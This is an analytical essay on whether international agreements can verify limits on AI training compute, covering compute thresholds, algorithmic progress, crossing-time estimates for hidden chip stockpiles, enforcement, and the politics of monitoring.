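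Using 500 in the formula for the capability requirement would be a mistake. The calculation assumes that test scores follow effective compute closely and that Anthropic's computation grows at the industry's average rate. METR also measured how fast the best models were improving, not how fast the computation needed for an old capability was falling. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic had them removed from the public version.

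Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". As long as its methods stay secret, they reduce the computation Anthropic needs much more than they reduce anyone else's. Leaks, published research and distillation would spread some of the benefit, but nobody knows how quickly.

The speed-up may also differ between capabilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of four measures. All three concentrate on programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Hacking and AI research involve many tasks that a computer can check. Laboratory biology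 involves far fewer, so the computation needed for dangerous capabilities in that field may be falling more slowly.

METR's finding therefore makes a rapid fall in the computation required more likely, especially for hacking and AI research, and makes the old figure of 3 times a year look even more out of date. But it doesn't give a reliable new figure for a project outside Anthropic.

### Training computation as a first filter

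If the amount of training computation that makes a model dangerous keeps changing, regulators have to decide whether to keep using it as a measure. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends training computation as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. More computation generally means a more capable model. A developer can work out the total before training starts, and an outsider can check it. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler accept that computation is an imperfect measure of risk, and would use tests of the model to decide which safeguards it needs.

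Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued the opposite in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker considers the relationship between computation and risk too uncertain and fast-changing for a fixed threshold to be useful. Small models often outperform much larger ones, and measures of training computation don't capture improvements made after training. Hooker also objects that governments never properly justified the thresholds they chose.

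One of Hooker's examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B soon outperformed. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about four times as much text, so its training took about a fifth of the computation. That is still a large fall in seven months, but the example is weaker evidence against a limit on computation than against a limit on a model's size.

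Evidence since 2024 supports both sides. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how OpenAI made each new generation of GPT roughly a hundred times larger until GPT-5. GPT-5 took less computation than GPT-4.5 and was much better, which supports Hooker. OpenAI then returned to a very large run for GPT-6 Astra, which in September 2026 had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's capability index, 166. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and did better at software engineering.

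Training computation distinguishes the capabilities of a 10²⁷ FLOP model from those of a 10²⁴ FLOP model fairly well, at least among models of the same period. It is a poor guide when models differ in computation by only five or ten times, or when they are of different kinds, as with biological models.

To deal with changing methods, Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update the thresholds and add other triggers. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models but also many more harmless ones, and a threshold that catches nearly every model saves regulators little work. Hooker would prefer thresholds that adjust as the field changes, along with an index that combines computation with other signs of risk. But a threshold based only on each year's largest models would rise, while the computation needed for any particular dangerous capability falls.

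An index of this kind would work better for models that companies have announced than for secret ones a government is trying to find, because nobody can test a model they don't know exists. Outsiders may be able to estimate how much computation a hidden project could have done, but little else about its model. Because estimates of recent progress disagree so much, they would have to allow for Hooker's objection by looking for runs well below their best estimate of the computation that dangerous capabilities require, perhaps a tenth of it.

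## Whether dangerous training can fall below the limit of detection

Monitors can rule out a secret dangerous model only if training one takes more computing power than anyone could hide. The case for verifiable limits on AI training therefore rests on four claims:

1. A model with a given dangerous capability takes at least R FLOP to train.
2. A hidden project can perform at most F FLOP in the time it has.
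3. R is larger than F.
4. R stays larger than F for as long as the agreement has to last.

If all four are true, anyone who trains such a model has to use either hardware that inspectors already watch or so much hidden hardware that monitors would find it. If any is false, a government could pass every inspection and still train the model somewhere else.

### How well anyone knows R and F

Published training figures give only an upper limit on R. If a company trains a model with a dangerous capability using 10²⁶ FLOP, that proves 10²⁶ FLOP is enough, but not that a smaller run would have failed. The argument requires a lower limit, and the closest thing to one is the record of smaller models that lack the capability, but their developers may have used worse methods or different data.

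R also depends on which strong models a project can download and improve. For specialised biological models, R may be too low for any limit on hidden hardware to help.

F depends on all of a project's hidden chips, at every site. At 40% utilisation, each H100e performs about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP a year. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. Together, those chips could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, eight times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. They have many different owners, so this isn't an estimate of F for any real project, but it shows that a large F is physically possible.

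With so much uncertainty, it isn't very reassuring if the best guess for R is larger than the best guess for F. Suppose the best guesses are 10²⁷ for R and 10²⁶ for F, each with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. If the errors are independent, there is about a 24% chance that F is already larger than R. For that chance to be 5%, the best guess for R would have to be about 200 times the best guess for F.

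### How long the gap would last

If better training methods divide R by a factor of g each year, it falls to F after t years, where

t = ln(R/F) ÷ ln(g)

This is the crossing time. A hidden project that runs 10,000 H100e for a year gives F = 1.25 × 10²⁶. If R = 10²⁷, R is eight times F, and with g = 3 the crossing time is about 1.9 years.

The table shows how the crossing time, in years, changes under other assumptions. These times are not forecasts. A value of 1.5 for g represents a world where governments have slowed AI research, 3 is the cautious estimate of recent progress, and 10 is closer to the best current guess.

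| Hidden hardware (H100e) | F in one year (FLOP) | R = 10²⁷, g = 1.5 | R = 10²⁷, g = 3 | R = 10²⁷, g = 10 | R = 10²⁶, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 6.3 × 10²⁷ | Already crossed | Already crossed | Already crossed | Already crossed |
| 10,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | Already crossed |
| 1,000 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 10.8 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 16.5 | 6.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
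| 16 | 2 × 10²³ | 21.0 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 5.7 |

A run that started at the crossing time would take another year, so the model would be finished a year later than the table suggests.

Crossing times depend on the logarithm of the amount of hardware that can be hidden, so even large improvements in detection add relatively little time. If monitors could limit hidden hardware to 1,000 H100e instead of 10,000, they would gain about two years with g = 3 and one year with g = 10. Slowing progress from g = 3 to g = 1.5 would make every crossing time 2.7 times as long.

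The hidden hardware may also change over time. If its computing power changes by a factor of h each year, the formula becomes

t = ln(R/F) ÷ ln(g × h)

A project that lost a fifth of its chips each year and couldn't replace them would have h = 0.8. With 10,000 H100e at the start, its crossing time would rise from 1.9 to 2.4 years if g = 3, and from 5.1 to 11.4 years if g = 1.5. If methods improved by less than 25% a year, the chips would fail faster than R fell, and the project would never catch up. A project that could keep adding or upgrading chips would catch up sooner.

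For R to stay above F for ten years, R must start at least g¹⁰ times as large as F. If R starts at 10²⁷ and g is 3, hidden hardware must total less than two H100s. The limit is about 1,400 H100e if g is 1.5, and about 13,000 if g is 1.2. Monitoring hardware therefore can't support a ten-year agreement by itself if methods keep improving threefold a year and hidden projects can use them.

### Which part of enforcement fails first

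Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by dividing enforcement into three jobs. Inspectors have to stop people from using declared chips to break the rules, stop new chips from going to undeclared sites, and find old chips that are already hidden. As R falls, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

They argue that inspectors can watch a declared chip however small the forbidden run is. If the inspectors are still unsure, the operator can cut the power to the whole site. For new chips, the last resort is to halt production. A much lower R might one day make a secret chip factory worthwhile, but the factory would still be easier to find than the small data centres that monitors would be looking for by then. The search for old chips has no such fallback, and it gets harder as the sites shrink. If it fails, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to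 show".

This seems right about the search but a little too optimistic about declared chips. To rule out a small run at a large site, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the computation there, and the required share rises as R falls. Governments could shut the site down, but it might be one of the most valuable in the country's industry. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only what is technically possible, and they acknowledge that legal and commercial obstacles may arise before technical ones.

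If inspectors track every new chip, they only have to search for old ones once, so it is better to start early. With g = 3, inspectors who start two years from now will have to find clusters a ninth of the size that would matter today. Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, though, because progress may be easier on the other two jobs.

### Setting limits far below what sensors can find

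Scher and colleagues would require registration of clusters as small as 16 H100e, about 600 times smaller than the 10,000 H100e clusters that satellites can find. The 1974 treaty on nuclear tests instead set its limit far above the smallest test that instruments could detect.

A registration limit has two advantages even if sensors can't check it. The first is that monitors who find an unregistered cluster don't have to prove what its chips were doing, because failing to register it is already a violation. The second is that a project has to exceed the limit many times over before it becomes dangerous. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a year takes about 8,000 H100e, or 500 times the registration limit. Evidence of even a small part of that hardware, from an informant or a sales record, would justify an investigation.

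Their limit on training runs, 10²⁴ FLOP, leaves a similar margin, but better training methods would eliminate it. With g = 3, in a little over six years a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as a 10²⁷ FLOP run does today. With g = 10, it would take three years. Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, but that would make violations even harder to detect.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware. They would ban work that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. If the ban reduced g to 1.5, the margin would last 17 years. They think an agreement may have to last for decades, so 17 years might not be enough without further cuts to the limit.

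Verifying a ban on research is probably harder than verifying a ban on large training runs. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews and protection for whistleblowers, among other measures, but nobody has measured how well these would work. A few researchers with a small cluster would be hard to find, but the limits on hardware might hold them back if better methods come mainly from large experiments.

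The low limits also work better against companies than against governments, which control the police who would enforce them.

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but accept that new capabilities or methods could make it less effective. It would also have to cover nearly every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

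### Whether a small share of the world's chips is dangerous

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, a hidden Chinese project has about 500,000 H100e, which could perform 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If R is 10²⁷, the project can train a dangerous model from the start, so by the four claims above, the agreement has already failed. The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects the agreement to hold for years, because the rest of the world has about 200 million H100e.

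The disagreement is about whether a hidden project is dangerous once its model can do a certain harmful thing, whatever anyone else has (an absolute danger), or only when the model gives its owner a large enough lead over everyone else (a relative danger). The AI Futures Project worries most about a relative danger, in which AI systems take over AI research, improve their successors at an accelerating pace, and give one country a decisive advantage over its rivals. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's forecast that a project with 1.5% of the world's computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach that point.

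The forecast assumes that computing power largely determines how fast AI systems can do research, because they need it both to think and to run experiments. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, says the group estimates that ten times as much computing power makes research about five times as fast. This estimate allows a rough check of the forecast. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research. A project with 1.5% of the world's total would have 3 million, or about 1/33 of the 100 million used for research. It would therefore take about 12 years to do what the world does in one, which fits the forecast.

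The rule fits less well for the smaller project of 500,000 H100e. By that rule, the project would be about 40 times slower, but a commenter on the group's announcement inferred from the scenario that it would reach superintelligence around 2044, some 14 years after the pause. The group's full model evidently includes a source of progress for the hidden project that the simple rule leaves out, and one likely candidate is research that other people publish.

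The most common objection also concerns publication. One commenter asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years for what looked like one year of remaining work, when Plan A would make nearly all AI research public. The group replied that the project would have far fewer chips than a normal one. That is a good answer if chips are the project's main constraint, but a weaker one if somebody publishes a much more efficient method, which another commenter thought likely.

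The AI Futures Project accepts that methods can leak to hidden projects and designed Plan A partly for that reason. The plan would hold back better methods and let AI advance mainly through more chips, which a hidden project can't copy. A critic replied that regulators would probably be unable to slow progress in methods by more than half. Halving the pace on a logarithmic scale would reduce g from 10 to 3.2, which would double the crossing times but still leave them short.

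### What growth in lawful computing does to the risk

Allowing lawful computing to grow makes a fixed stock of hidden chips less important. In Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. If the hidden project couldn't add any chips, its share of the total would fall from 0.25% to roughly 0.0025% by 2033.

Forethought argues that this growth creates a new danger at known sites. If the agreement broke down in 2033, AI systems could use the extra hardware to improve themselves about 25 times as fast as they could have in 2030, so a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 they could do it about 600 times as fast, and the same process would take less than a day. A government that secretly broke the rules in its declared data centres might finish before anyone reacted, and Forethought thinks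 that even a few days' delay in detection could be fatal.

Plan A makes small hidden clusters less of a worry, but it requires extremely fast detection at large declared ones, followed by a fast response. Under the plan, American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where each country could destroy the other's. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out such an attack, because the other country would destroy its data centres in return and much of the world's industry would depend on these data centres by then.

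Forethought leans towards the reverse policy, at least at first. Governments would stop adding hardware and let AI advance slowly through better methods. That would avoid the chip build-up, but Forethought admits that better methods are more likely than hardware to reach hidden projects. It suggests favouring methods that work only at large scale, or only on chips that hidden projects don't have.

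A complete halt would make hidden chips matter more. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote that 100,000 hidden GPUs would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might bring a significant one if everyone else had stopped. By 2040 the hidden project might have made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and be only a few years from automating AI research. The commenter who had proposed the halt was less worried and put the chance that spies would uncover such a project at more than 70%. The commenter also thought most GPUs would break within about five years, in which case a project that couldn't replace its chips would run short of them long before 2040.

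The relative argument doesn't apply to every danger. If a model can help someone make a contagious virus, it makes little difference whether its owner has 0.25% of the world's chips or 25%. The argument partly applies to hacking, because defenders with stronger models may find and fix software flaws before an attacker uses them.

The AI Futures Project doesn't expect its approach to work forever either. *Introducing Plan A* says that agreements of this kind become impossible once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could hide so few computers. The project expects this within a few decades, which is one reason the plan calls for finishing its work on AI safety in a decade or two. Another is that arms control agreements often don't last. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting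 American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even if governments agreed on R, F and g, they would still have to decide how large a margin they wanted. Daley argues that this is a political decision, as it was in the nuclear talks of 1963.

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China have to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Neither would have to stop training, but each would get some warning of what the other is doing. The two governments would have to settle how large an undeclared run the system must catch, with what probability and how quickly. They would also need rules for adding up a run spread over several sites, and for deciding when better methods had made the limit obsolete. Engineers can estimate the risks of each choice but can't say which risk is acceptable. Opponents could cite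 any remaining gap as proof that nobody can verify the agreement.

Governments can't simply close the gaps with more monitoring, because monitoring also reveals secrets. Data on a site's chips could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power in a crisis, or whether the site does military work. Even brief summaries, collected over months, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

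Some technologies are easier to inspect than others. Daley cites a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres fall in between because they are large and visible but do many kinds of work.

Daley's main concern is that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying will share less data. The other side then becomes less certain that the government is complying, and opponents at home use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analytical tools can speed this up because they extract more information from the same data, including information the inspected country wanted to keep private.

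The crossing-time formula suggests that tightening monitoring could be unattractive. Reducing the hidden hardware that monitors might miss from 10,000 to 1,000 H100e could take far more intrusive inspections. With g = 3, it would delay the crossing by about two years, after which the argument over access would start again.

Daley proposes monitoring that shows whether a country is complying, reveals as little else as possible, and lets that country check what the inspectors collected. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. It is still uncertain whether this would work for a whole agreement, against a hostile state.

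In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a critique of Plan A, Friedman points out that monitoring can show whether a country broke a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology and leaders change. The parties would also have to trust the first declarations, the instruments, the inspectors and the standard of evidence, so Friedman rejects the idea that the agreement could work without trust.

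*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes over what to prohibit, other than leaders bargaining with and threatening each other. It also notes that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas a warning about dangerous AI would probably come from experts who disagreed with each other. A leader would have to decide on that basis whether to destroy a rival's data centres. The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loosely structured agreement would be better than none.

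### Which missed violations would matter

Undetected training runs matter to the extent that a cheater would gain from them, if we apply the standard that advisers to the US Congress proposed for nuclear tests in 1988.

Today, a developer would usually gain very little from a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The run would break Scher and colleagues' proposed limit, but anyone can already download models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about four and five times as much computation to train. A government might still want to know about the run, because it could be practice for a larger one or a sign of a bigger stock of hidden chips. In a few years, a run of the same size could be much more serious.

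A secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP would be significant today under almost any agreement, because it could produce a model close to the frontier. Under Plan A, it would matter less if others had far more computing power, unless the model had a capability dangerous in itself. A biological model trained on data about human viruses could be significant however small it was, and a government that judged an agreement by whether it could catch such models would conclude that the agreement had failed.

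Some of the most serious violations might not involve a large training run. A hidden cluster could run many copies of a model that someone else had trained, or use that model to look for better training methods. An agreement that counted only training FLOP would miss both uses, although a register of chips might reveal the cluster.

How much a missed run matters also depends on how long a lead in AI lasts. Daley's agreement makes most sense if neither country expects a temporary lead to become permanent. In that case, a country that discovered a rival's secret run a few months late could still catch up. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, missing even one frontier run might be unacceptable, and the country in front would have less reason to let anyone monitor it.
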